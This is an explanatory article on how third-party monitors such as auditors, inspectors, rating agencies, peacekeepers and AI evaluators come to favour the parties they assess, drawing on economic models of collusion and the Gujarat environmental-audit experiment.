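# Capture of third-party monitors by the parties they assess, in AI and other sectors

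## What does it mean for a monitor to be captured?

A third-party monitor is a person or body that inspects an organisation from outside and reports its findings to others. Examples include auditors of company accounts, factory inspectors, ceasefire observers, peacekeepers and evaluators who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities. People act on a monitor's report because they assume the monitor has no stake in the result. A captured monitor has acquired such a stake, and its work has come to favour the party it inspects.

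Monitoring involves three roles. The assessed party is the firm, government or armed group under inspection. The monitor inspects it and reports the findings. The relying party is whoever acts on the report, such as a regulator, investors, an insurer or the public. One organisation can have two roles at once. In a monitored ceasefire, for example, each side is an assessed party because the monitor inspects its troops, and also a relying party because it acts on reports about the enemy's troops.

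The relying party can rarely check the report for itself. An investor has no right to enter a company's warehouse and count the stock, and an army cannot send its officers across the front line to look for hidden artillery. Even with access, most readers of an audit would not know what to look for. In a company with ten thousand shareholders, one who paid for a second audit would bear the whole cost and get a ten-thousandth of the benefit. Later events do not quickly show whether the report was right, since a badly wired building can stand for decades without a fire. A relying party can sometimes commission a back-check, in which a second party repeats part of the assessment, but the second party needs the same access as the first, and the evidence may be gone by then. In practice, relying parties mostly judge whether the monitor is trustworthy instead of checking its report.

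Monitors look at very different things. A peacekeeping mission patrols and staffs observation posts where fighting has stopped, or where the parties have promised to stop it. Its members record troop movements, weapons, shooting and harm to civilians, look into complaints from either side, and report to the body that sent them, which for a United Nations mission is the Security Council. Many missions also have orders to protect civilians. An auditor traces a sample of a company's transactions to invoices, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning error large enough to change a reader's decision. An AI evaluator tests whether a model can, for instance, break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. Some evaluators also examine the developer's safeguards and internal records. Evaluators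 report to the developer, a government or the public, and often to more than one. An embedded evaluator does the same work with staff placed inside the developer, who can use some of its internal systems and talk to its employees.

### From captured regulators to captured monitors

The idea of capture comes from the study of regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's coercive power to keep out rivals, keep prices up or hold back substitutes for its product. Voters pay for this, but following each such decision would take more effort than it is worth to them.

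Stigler's favourite example was the oil import quota, which he estimated cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. He reckoned the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. He also studied the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

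Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article, though later readers attached it to him. ProMarket's essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary is otherwise admiring, but the first weakness it lists is that Stigler's sentence about industry acquiring regulation claims too much.

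The more serious problem is inferring capture from who benefits. Stigler held that one should deduce a regulation's true purpose from its effects, so that whoever gained was the intended beneficiary. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that every policy moves money around, so a search for winners will always find some. They also give an older example of weak evidence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since with age it would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected them to.

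For monitors, reasoning from who benefits is hopeless. An honest clean audit helps a company exactly as much as a dishonest one.

Carpenter and Moss therefore set a stricter standard. They define regulation as captured when it repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must offer an account of the public interest that an opponent could show to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but they think false allegations are the greater danger because people allege capture so freely.

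They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from the regulation, though less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency and a new policy. The distinction applies well to monitors. A slightly timid inspector is still worth having, but one who passes everything may be worse than none, because people will trust the certificate and take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

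Two parts of the definition need changing before it fits monitors. The first is the public interest, which is notoriously hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the aims that a legislature has written into statute. Monitors have a firmer standard, since the parties relying on them want a report that follows the evidence. The second is intent. Carpenter and Moss count regulators who have come to think like the industry as captured only if firms deliberately set out to shape that thinking. But a false audit can lose shareholders money whether or not anyone planned the friendship that led to it.

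A monitor is captured when its conduct or reports undergo a lasting shift towards the interests of a party it assesses and away from those of the relying parties. The word "lasting" keeps the old requirement of repetition. A single crooked inspection is corruption, but it may be an isolated case. The definition does not require intent, which makes capture easier to allege, so anyone alleging it must meet the counterfactual test below.

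### Five routes

Bribery is the simplest way to capture a monitor. The assessed party gives the monitor money or a favour in return for a particular report, and both know what they are exchanging.

A monitor can also be captured through commercial dependence, without any bargain. It earns fees from the party it assesses, or hopes for another contract or a job there, and it can tell without being told which reports would put these at risk. This can happen to public bodies too. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking agency, seems to have attracted banks, whose fees supported it, by promising lax rules.

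Access dependence can arise without any payment. The monitor needs the assessed party to keep granting it access, which might be a visa, a flight clearance, the company's files or an account on an unreleased AI model. If the monitor publishes something unwelcome, it may lose that access the next year. Kwak's survey of the literature describes a related weakness, in which an agency acting in good faith depends on regulated firms for its information and lacks the means to examine that information sceptically.

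Sympathy formed by closeness changes what the monitor believes. People who spend their days with a firm's staff learn its vocabulary and its difficulties, and may begin to see its problems as the ones that need solving. Kwak quotes Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority, on supervisors who drifted into solving problems with a bank when they should have been enforcing the rules on it. In an interview with ProMarket, Kwak said this kind of capture is better thought of as an outcome than as a strategy, which is a good reason not to require intent. It is also hard to prevent. Ayres and Braithwaite observe in *Tripartism* (published online in 2018) that the conditions under which inspectors and firms learn to cooperate often also let capture and corruption grow.

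The last route, taking a side in a conflict, can capture a monitor before it arrives. A government that contributes troops to a peacekeeping mission may already be allied with one of the armies in the conflict, or want that army's enemy to lose. The assessed party does not need to offer anything, because the monitor, or whoever commands it, already gains from that party's success.

Past work in the industry, liking its people, wanting to return and lenient enforcement do not necessarily go together in a captured monitor. In the best-known attempt to measure capture, *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Makkai and Braithwaite studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found that three attitudes the theory treated as one were separate: identification with the industry, sympathy with the particular problems homes had in meeting the standards, and a lack of toughness about enforcement.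 Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in attitude. Identification and sympathy were associated with hopes of a future job in a nursing home, but past employment did not predict them.

These results concern attitudes, which do not match the five routes neatly. If anything, they link two of the routes, since the inspectors with a career interest in the industry were also more sympathetic to it. But they show that an inspector can be captured in one sense and not in another, and that employment history is less informative than one would think. More surprisingly, neither attitudes nor job histories explained much of how toughly inspectors enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on an inspector's character, and they called restrictions on hiring from and into the industry a flawed policy.

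Over time, the tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave. An inspectorate can therefore become more lenient even if no inspector's views change.

### The test

Anyone who suspects a report should ask whether the monitor would have produced a different one from the same evidence if it had nothing to gain or lose from the assessed party. Possible gains and losses include money, access, a friendship, and the victory of a side the monitor favours.

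Suppose a grain silo needs a yearly safety certificate before an insurer will cover it. Grain dust can explode, so a silo fails if the dust on its walkways is more than three millimetres deep. The inspector measures at twelve points, finds five millimetres at two of them, and passes the silo. The silo's owner has nineteen others, and the fees for inspecting them all provide most of the inspector's income. To test whether that income influenced her decision, one could give her twelve readings to an inspector who will never work for this owner, or look up what she wrote about similar readings at silos belonging to owners she doesn't depend on. If the answer in both cases is "fail", her income probably explains the pass. If the same thing happens at the owner's other silos year after year, she is captured.

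Now suppose she misread the gauge and wrote down two millimetres. She would have passed the silo whoever owned it, so this is incompetence. In The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, Cary Coglianese warns that laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence can all produce results that favour an industry, even consistently. A careless inspector overlooks real faults far more often than she invents false ones, so nearly all her mistakes help the owner. A run of errors in the owner's favour therefore does not prove capture.

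Or suppose that her contract told her to check the walls for cracks and nothing else. Another inspector with the same narrow mandate would have written the same report. It still matters who drafted the contract. If the owner did and the insurer accepted it, the owner influenced the report by setting its scope. Doole, Stephens and Bertram argue for a wide definition of capture for this kind of reason, treating capture as a risk at every point in a regulatory system.

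Whether fear counts as capture is harder to decide. If the foreman threatens to have the monitor beaten, she does have something to lose, and her report would be different without the threat. Carpenter and Moss count threats of political or legal retaliation among the mechanisms of capture. A threat to cancel a contract or withdraw access is plainly capture through dependence. Violence is better classed separately as coercion, because the remedy is to protect the monitor, and changing who pays her would not help. This distinction is a convention, and some cases will fit both categories.

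The remaining possibility is honest agreement. Perhaps the dust was limestone, which does not burn, and she would have passed any silo on those readings. Real cases are usually harder to judge. Kwak describes a lawsuit in which a Californian customer challenged Citibank's late fees under state law. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which put them beyond the reach of California's law. The rule looks like a favour to the bank, but one can argue, as Kwak concedes, that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee limits makes credit cheaper, and the agency may simply have read the statute that way. Sincere officials can still be captured, because closeness works by changing what people sincerely believe. The test is whether an official without those ties would have reached the same view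 from the same material.

The test as worded has a gap. An inspector who suspects she would find a problem on the walkway can choose not to climb it, and her report will still match her evidence. "The same evidence" must therefore include whatever she could have learned by looking or asking, within her mandate and in reasonable safety. This matters most for access dependence, where the easiest way for a monitor to keep its access is to avoid requesting visits that the assessed party would find awkward.

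Nobody can directly observe what a monitor would have reported without the influence of the party it assesses. Coglianese makes the same point about lobbying: anyone can see the lobbying, but measuring its influence requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. Researchers can often make such a comparison for auditors and inspectors, because many of them apply one standard to many firms, and a researcher can vary who pays or send in a second inspector. This may be harder for AI evaluators, since an evaluator may be one of very few outsiders to see a given model before release. A ceasefire usually has only one monitoring mission, so evidence of capture has to come from drafts, internal messages and the testimony of people who saw the report change.

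## When does a false report pay?

It is hard to show afterwards that a monitor's interests changed its report, but easier to work out beforehand when the monitor would gain from a false one. Economists have done this since the 1970s, using models in which everyone is selfish and calculates their gains correctly. Most real monitors have more scruples, but the models help to identify what pushes a monitor towards a false report and to predict what would reduce that pressure.

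### A supervisor who can hide evidence

Much of the later work builds on a model from Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). A principal (the relying party) wants a job done, an agent (the assessed party) does it, and a supervisor (the monitor) watches the agent for the principal. The agent knows whether the job is easy or hard, but the principal sees only the result. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how hard the job is and sometimes learns nothing. She can hide this proof but cannot forge it, and she can make a bargain with the agent that the principal never sees.

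Suppose a city hires a contractor to dig a 10,000-metre trench for water pipes. Digging costs 100 a metre in hard ground and 70 in soft ground, and the contractor knows which it is. The city doesn't, so it has to offer 1 million, because a contractor facing hard ground would refuse anything less. If the ground is soft, he makes a profit of 300,000. The city therefore sends a geologist. If she brings back soil cores that prove the ground is soft, the city will pay the contractor only 700,000. If she finds nothing conclusive, it will still pay 1 million.

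Suppose the supervisor has cores showing that the ground is soft. Handing them over would cost the contractor 300,000, so he will pay up to that amount to suppress them. If the city pays her a flat fee, she gains nothing by handing them over, and a small bribe is enough. If the city offers a bonus of 100,000 for proof, a bribe of 150,000 still leaves both her and the contractor better off. Once the bonus reaches 300,000, no bribe can make them both better off. The principal (here, the city) must therefore reward the supervisor for proof with at least as much as the agent (the contractor) would pay to hide it. Proof that the ground is hard doesn't create this problem, because the contractor wants the city to see it.

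This honesty is expensive. The city pays 700,000 to the contractor and 300,000 to the geologist, the same total it would have paid without her. It can recover some of the money in advance by lowering her basic fee. If she has an even chance of finding proof, she expects 150,000 in bonuses and might accept a basic fee that much lower. But few people want to gamble so much of their income, and her basic fee may have been less than 150,000 to begin with. In Tirole's model, the supervisor dislikes risk, so the principal has to compensate her for bearing it.

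The city can save money in two ways. First, it can offer the geologist a bonus smaller than the bribe, because a bribe is usually worth less to the person who receives it, who has to conceal it and cannot spend it freely, than to the person who pays it. If 300,000 in secret payments is worth only 200,000 to her, a bonus of 200,000 will keep her honest. Second, the city can reduce what the contractor stands to gain. He makes 30 on each metre of soft ground that he digs at the hard-ground price. If the city orders only 8,000 metres whenever it lacks proof, his largest possible bribe falls to 240,000, and the bonus can fall with it. The drawback is that the trench is shorter even where the ground really is hard. Tirole's principal similarly asks less of the agent than would otherwise be efficient, to reduce the gains from collusion.

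The contractor might also pay the geologist not to drill. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover this kind of bargain. Suppose the ground is soft, and drilling costs the geologist 20,000 of her own money and produces proof half the time. With a bonus of 300,000, she expects to make 130,000 from drilling after costs. The contractor expects to lose 150,000 if she drills, so both gain if he pays her 140,000 not to. To prevent this, the city would have to raise the bonus to 340,000. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore such bargains when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. When looking for evidence is expensive, a bonus just large enough to stop her from hiding it may not be enough to make her look.

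Soil cores also make the problem easier than it often is. Many monitors report judgements, such as that a bond is safe or a hospital well run, and nobody can prove what they thought. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, study a supervisor with soft information of this kind. If she did not mind risk, the principal could give her the profits of the whole venture, so that a false report would cost her own money. If she does, the best contract balances her incentive to reveal what she knows against her need for insurance. This contract is the same as one from a simpler model with hard evidence, in which bribes lose some of their value when they are paid. The loss depends on how much is at stake, how accurate her information is and how much she dislikes risk.

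### The honesty condition

Few outside monitors receive a bonus for bad news. More often, bad news costs them business. Consider a monitor that has found something adverse and is deciding whether to report it. If it does, it expects to lose business or access worth V. If it files a clean report instead, it keeps the business and may also receive a side payment, b. But there is a chance, p, that someone will expose the false report, and exposure would cost the monitor L in penalties, lost clients and reputation. Honesty pays if

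p × L ≥ V + b

Suppose a client is worth 200,000 a year to the monitor and would otherwise stay for five years, making 1 million in all. An adverse report has a 60% chance of losing the client, so V is 600,000. Nobody offers a bribe, so b is zero. If exposure would cost the monitor 5 million and p, the chance of exposure, is 5%, the expected cost of lying is 250,000, so lying leaves the monitor 350,000 better off on average. Honesty pays once p is above 12%, since 12% of 5 million is 600,000. With a bribe of 100,000, p would have to exceed 14%.

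V covers only the business lost because of the adverse report. If one client in ten would leave even after a clean report, the adverse report raises the chance of losing a client by only 0.5, and V falls to 500,000.

If exposure would put the monitor out of business, the 5 million could be its entire income for five years. The client in the example then provides a fifth of that income, and the required p is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. If the client provided three-fifths, p would have to be 36%. For the grain-silo inspector who earns nearly everything from one owner, p would have to be close to 60%. Losing a large client costs more, and a monitor that depends on that client has less other business to lose if someone exposes the lie.

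Rating agencies give opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. For bonds built from American subprime mortgages, a few customers brought them most of the deals. Twelve arrangers, the banks that put these bonds together, accounted for 80% of the deals in a sample that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010, *The Credit Ratings Game*). In the paper's model, an agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for an issuer that comes back often or brings large deals.

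### Changing the terms

Random assignment reduces V to roughly zero, because the client cannot reward a lenient monitor or drop a strict one if a regulator draws the monitor's name from a list each year. In the example, even a 5% chance of exposure would then outweigh any bribe up to 250,000. The client could still try bribery, but unlike the threat of taking business elsewhere, a bribe requires an explicit offer, which is a crime in many places and leaves evidence.

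Back-checks raise p. If a second party repeats one assessment in five, and a repeat catches a false report 70% of the time, these checks alone expose 14% of false reports, which is just enough to make honesty pay in the example. The monitor must not know which of its reports will be checked, or it will be honest about those and lie about the rest. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined random assignment with back-checks and a change in how the auditors were paid.

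The person who does the back-check may be corruptible too. A 1993 article by the economists Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée examined collusion among auditors and the use of one auditor to check another. A second corruptible auditor can still help if each has a reason to betray the other. In the trench example, the city could send two geologists who each take their own cores. It promises that if only one of them produces proof, she will get 300,000 and the other will be dismissed. If both produce proof, each gets only her ordinary fee. To keep the cores hidden, the contractor would have to pay each geologist at least 300,000, or 600,000 in total, but he gains only 300,000 from the secret. He therefore bribes neither, both report honestly, and the city pays no bonus.

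The scheme depends on the two geologists distrusting each other. If they work together year after year, they can agree with the contractor to split the 300,000 three ways, because each geologist trusts the other to keep quiet. The scheme also fails if the contractor chooses the second geologist and can withhold her next job.

Higher pay can increase L, because a monitor with a well-paid post has more to lose. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and checking their work. Suppose an inspector works for two years, can accept a bribe of 10,000 each year, and has a 10% chance of losing her job if she does. In her last year, her pay must exceed what she could earn elsewhere by 100,000, since a 10% chance of losing 100,000 just balances the bribe. She needs no extra pay in her first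 year, because taking a bribe would already put the next year's extra 100,000 at risk.

A premium ten times the bribe is expensive. The government can recover it by asking the inspector to post a bond of 100,000 when she starts. She forfeits the bond if the government catches her, and otherwise gets it back through her final year's pay. However, a new inspector may not be able to raise the money.

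Raising client fees does not help in the same way. If every client in the earlier example paid 20% more, L would rise from 5 million to 6 million, but V would also rise, from 600,000 to 720,000, so p would still have to be 12%. Higher pay makes a monitor more honest only if an adverse report does not put that pay at risk.

Becker and Stigler also suggested making enforcers partners of the victims, with a share in any compensation. This resembles the geologist's bonus. In the trench example, a less scrupulous geologist who could fake a soil core might do so to collect the bonus, or demand money from the contractor for not doing so. Tirole rules this out by assuming that nobody can forge evidence. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a reply to Becker and Stigler, argued that private enforcement is clearly preferable to public enforcement in fewer areas than they believed.

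Limited liability weakens deterrence by capping L. A small inspection company with 1 million in assets and future earnings cannot lose 5 million, because its owners can let it go bankrupt. Honesty then pays only if the chance of exposure is at least 60%. If the company has only 500,000 to lose, even certain exposure will not deter it, because an honest report would cost it 600,000. More frequent back-checks will not change this unless the regulator also requires a bond or insurance, or reduces V.

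Without this ceiling, the cheapest policy would be to check almost nothing and impose ruinous penalties. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 600 million gives the same expected loss as a 12% chance of losing 5 million. Economists have known for decades that their models tend towards such extremes. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that ideas of fairness and constitutional limits require a government's punishments to fit the crime. A country that cannot raise L much further has to pay for more checks to raise p.

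### Reputation

Rating agencies have long argued that they don't need such measures, because a dishonest agency would lose the trust its business depends on. Reputation does belong in L, and Bolton and colleagues worked out when it is large enough to keep an agency honest.

In their model, an agency sets a fee and then receives private, usually accurate information about whether an investment is good or bad. The agency proposes a rating, and the issuer decides whether to buy and publish it. No issuer pays for a bad rating, so an agency that finds a bad investment can report this and earn nothing, or call it good and collect the fee. If the investment later defaults, investors discover that the agency lied and ignore its ratings from then on.

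The result is a version of the honesty condition in which the agency inflates its rating if the fee is larger than the expected loss of reputation. This loss is the chance that the adverse information was right, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times the value of the agency's future business. Suppose the information is right 80% of the time, a quarter of bad investments default, and the agency's future business is worth 5 million. The expected loss is then 1 million, so an agency earning a fee of 600,000 tells the truth.

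Defaults are rarer in a boom. If only a tenth of bad investments default, the expected loss falls to 400,000, and the same agency will now lie for the same fee. The fee may also rise. Some investors in the model understand the agency's incentives and disregard ratings they know to be inflated. Others take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's pensions and their own pay barely depends on the returns. The more trusting investors there are, the more an issuer will pay for a good rating. Bolton and colleagues expect trusting investors to be more common in booms, when there seems less reason to check. Inflated ratings can therefore do the most damage in booms, which is also when reputation restrains agencies least.

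Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency earns trust with accurate ratings and then exploits it by selling inflated ones. The agency can repeat this cycle. It has less incentive to rate accurately when more of its business comes from complex products.

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, adding a second rating agency has mixed effects on honesty. Each agency can charge less for an inflated rating, because a second good rating adds less than the first. But each also has less future business to lose, since the two share the market. Competition is harmful over a broad range of cases because the issuer can collect two proposed ratings and publish only the better one. Investors could in principle learn more from two agencies than from one, but they often learn less. In a two-period version, where the value of a reputation is determined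 within the model, a single agency is always more efficient.

This result depends on assumptions that favour a monopoly more than real conditions would. The calculation counts only how well ratings guide investment, so it leaves out other ways a monopolist might use its power. The result is still a reason not to assume that more monitors will mean more accurate reports.

### Bias without a liar

A client who can choose among reports can mislead people even if every report is honest. Suppose three honest raters assess the same bond. Each rating is equally likely to be one notch too low, correct or one notch too high, and the errors are independent. Each rater is therefore right on average. The client sees all three ratings and publishes the highest.

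In 19 of the 27 equally likely combinations of errors, at least one rater is too high by a notch, so the published error is +1. In seven, the highest error is 0, and in one, all three raters are too low and the published error is −1. The average published error is (19 − 1) / 27, or about +0.67. With two raters it would be +0.44, and with ten it would be almost a full notch.

In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism to explain why the widely criticized inflation of ratings came long after issuers began paying for them in the 1970s. They argued that inflation began when assets became more complex. Honest raters mostly agree about a simple asset, so a client gains little by asking several of them. Their estimates vary more when the asset is complex. If the errors in the example were −2, 0 and +2, the published rating would be too high by 1.33 on average, even though no rater had become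 less honest.

Shopping was common in practice. Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, acknowledged that "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" (quoted by Bolton and colleagues). Issuers typically paid an agency only if its rating was published, so there was often no record of the agencies they had consulted and rejected.

Under the test from the previous section, none of the three raters is captured, because each would have written the same report with nothing at stake. The bias comes from the client's choice of what to publish, and replacing the raters with more honest ones would not reduce it. An investor could correct for the bias by subtracting 0.67 from the published rating, but only if they knew that the client had consulted three raters.

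The two problems need different remedies. New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies under which issuers would pay for a rating upfront, whatever it turned out to be. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the incentive to inflate, because the agency has already earned its fee. It does not prevent shopping, since the issuer can still suppress a rating it has paid for. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend publishing every rating an issuer requests. In the example, publishing all three ratings would bring the average error back to zero.

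Upfront payment has two weaknesses. An agency that earns the same fee for careless work as for careful work has less reason to improve its methods, so Bolton and colleagues suggest overseeing those methods. The other weakness is V, because an issuer that has paid upfront for this year's rating can still go elsewhere next year, and an agency that wants to keep the issuer's business will know this.

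### What the models leave out

The probability of exposure, p, is harder to estimate than it looks in the formula. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell perfectly whether the agency lied, which they call somewhat extreme. A real monitor can usually claim it made an honest mistake, and often nobody can prove otherwise. So p has to be the chance that someone both finds the error and shows that the monitor knew the report was false, which may be far lower than the chance that a bridge falls down or a borrower defaults.

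Exposure may also come very late, perhaps after the inspector who approved the wiring has retired. A loss of 5 million in twenty years, discounted at 5% a year, is worth about 1.9 million today. Honesty would then pay for the monitor in the main example only if the chance of exposure reached 32%.

Most of the models treat a report as either true or false, but a monitor can also play down what it found. It can describe a serious fault as "an area for improvement", or put it in an appendix. This may be enough to keep the client, and it is very hard to prove that such choices were dishonest. Heavy penalties for outright lies could therefore lead monitors to write vague reports instead of false ones, leaving investors or regulators little better informed.

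The formula also treats the monitor as a single decision-maker, but a real monitor is often a firm with many employees. Suppose a client provides a thousandth of an audit firm's income. Under the formula, the firm needs only a 0.06% chance of exposure to prefer honesty, so concern for its reputation should keep it honest. But the partner in charge may get half of her business from that client. For her, the required chance is closer to 30%, even if exposure would end her career, because her colleagues bear most of the damage to the firm's reputation. A large firm can therefore want accurate reports and still employ people who gain from writing inaccurate ones, unless it bases their pay and promotion on something other than the business they bring in.

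In Tirole's model, the principal wants the truth, but some real principals do not. An insurer competing for customers might prefer an inspector who passes more buildings, at least until it has to pay the claims. If the body that receives the report also prefers not to hear bad news, it has no reason to raise p or L, and an honest report may displease everyone who can reward the monitor.

Finally, the monitors in these models know the truth and decide whether to report it. The formula overestimates how often monitors will lie, because many people would refuse to do so for 350,000. It also leaves out monitors whose desire to keep a client has affected what they believe. A higher penalty for lying will not deter them, because they think they are telling the truth.

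## How much does it matter who chooses and pays the monitor?

In most audit markets, the assessed party chooses and pays the monitor. Economic models predict that this will bias reports, but they cannot predict by how much. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit with the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The state's High Court ordered the scheme after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019). Each factory hired its auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the factory and the board.

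Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. These rules gave auditors good reasons to be honest, but many charged too little to have taken all the measurements they reported. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time), and auditors and plants both said that a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. The visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

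For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most were small or medium-sized textile factories. A lottery assigned 233 plants to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

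In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where one would happen.

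In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system. Those plants' auditors did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay, so these checks show how auditors reported when they expected nobody to check their work.

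### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for particles in the smoke from a plant's boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-check readings. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did.

The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the back-checks did not. The back-checks would have bunched there too if plants had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants could already meet. They also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. For an auditor, writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring, whether the plant was dirty or clean, and less likely to attract attention than reporting very clean air.

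Across all the air and water pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings at these plants were within the limit, compared with 56% of back-checks. Duflo and colleagues count the 29-percentage-point difference as false reports of compliance. Under the new system, it shrank by 23 points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported some readings falsely, placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where only 14% of back-checks fell.

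More auditors applied to the new system than it could use, but more honest applicants do not explain the result. Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second, so the researchers could compare each of these firms' reports under the two systems. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant had not hired it, slightly more than the 15-point difference across all auditors.

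A stricter comparison subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's reading at each plant. On this measure, the new system removed nearly 70% of the under-reporting. When the comparison includes only audit firms that worked under both systems, the estimate is about a quarter smaller and no longer statistically significant. It is also less certain because there are fewer readings.

Missing audits don't seem to explain the result either. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year, and the most polluting plants may have been the least likely to file, but plants in the two groups filed at similar rates. Reweighting the plants that filed to resemble the whole sample barely changed the drop in reported compliance.

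The result bears on the distinction between capture and incompetence. Some auditors under the old system were careless and had not measured anything, but the same firms could measure when the terms changed, so their carelessness was part of what the plants had been paying for.

### What the plants emitted

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, gives a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants without separating the two.

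The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution seem to have been mainly the dirtiest fifth or so, and many of those were still over the limit afterwards.

The board's penalties probably explain this. When its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70% of cases. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an accurate report.

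The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest readings at the 99th percentile shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because these plants had records of violations and their other samples were also high. The evidence that auditors changed their reports is much stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

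The researchers also estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Every plant in the new system got a randomly drawn auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from the pool and whose work might be back-checked. Random assignment and back-checks act on different parts of the honesty condition, but 473 plants were too few to split into enough groups to test each change alone.

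The timing suggests that paying auditors a bonus for accuracy helped. The bonus started only in the second year, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at that point by about 0.26 standard deviations. It had been declining until then, and it did not jump under the old system. But the bonus was not randomly assigned, and the second year also brought a new draw of auditors and a demonstration, using their first-year readings, of how the researchers scored accuracy. Either could have contributed to the jump.

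Reports were already more accurate in the first year, before anyone had offered a bonus or set out a penalty, so fear of a heavy penalty is unlikely to explain the early improvement. The board received only summary figures on accuracy that year and could not have used them to punish a particular auditor, though auditors may still have feared losing their place in the new system.

Back-checks seem to have had some effect on their own. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a plant checked became more accurate at their other plants under that system, presumably because they realised they could be checked again. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative.

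Higher fees alone probably did little to make auditors report honestly. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average, but an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly. Being better off did not make auditors honest either, since audit firms working under both systems had the extra income in both and still reported differently under each.

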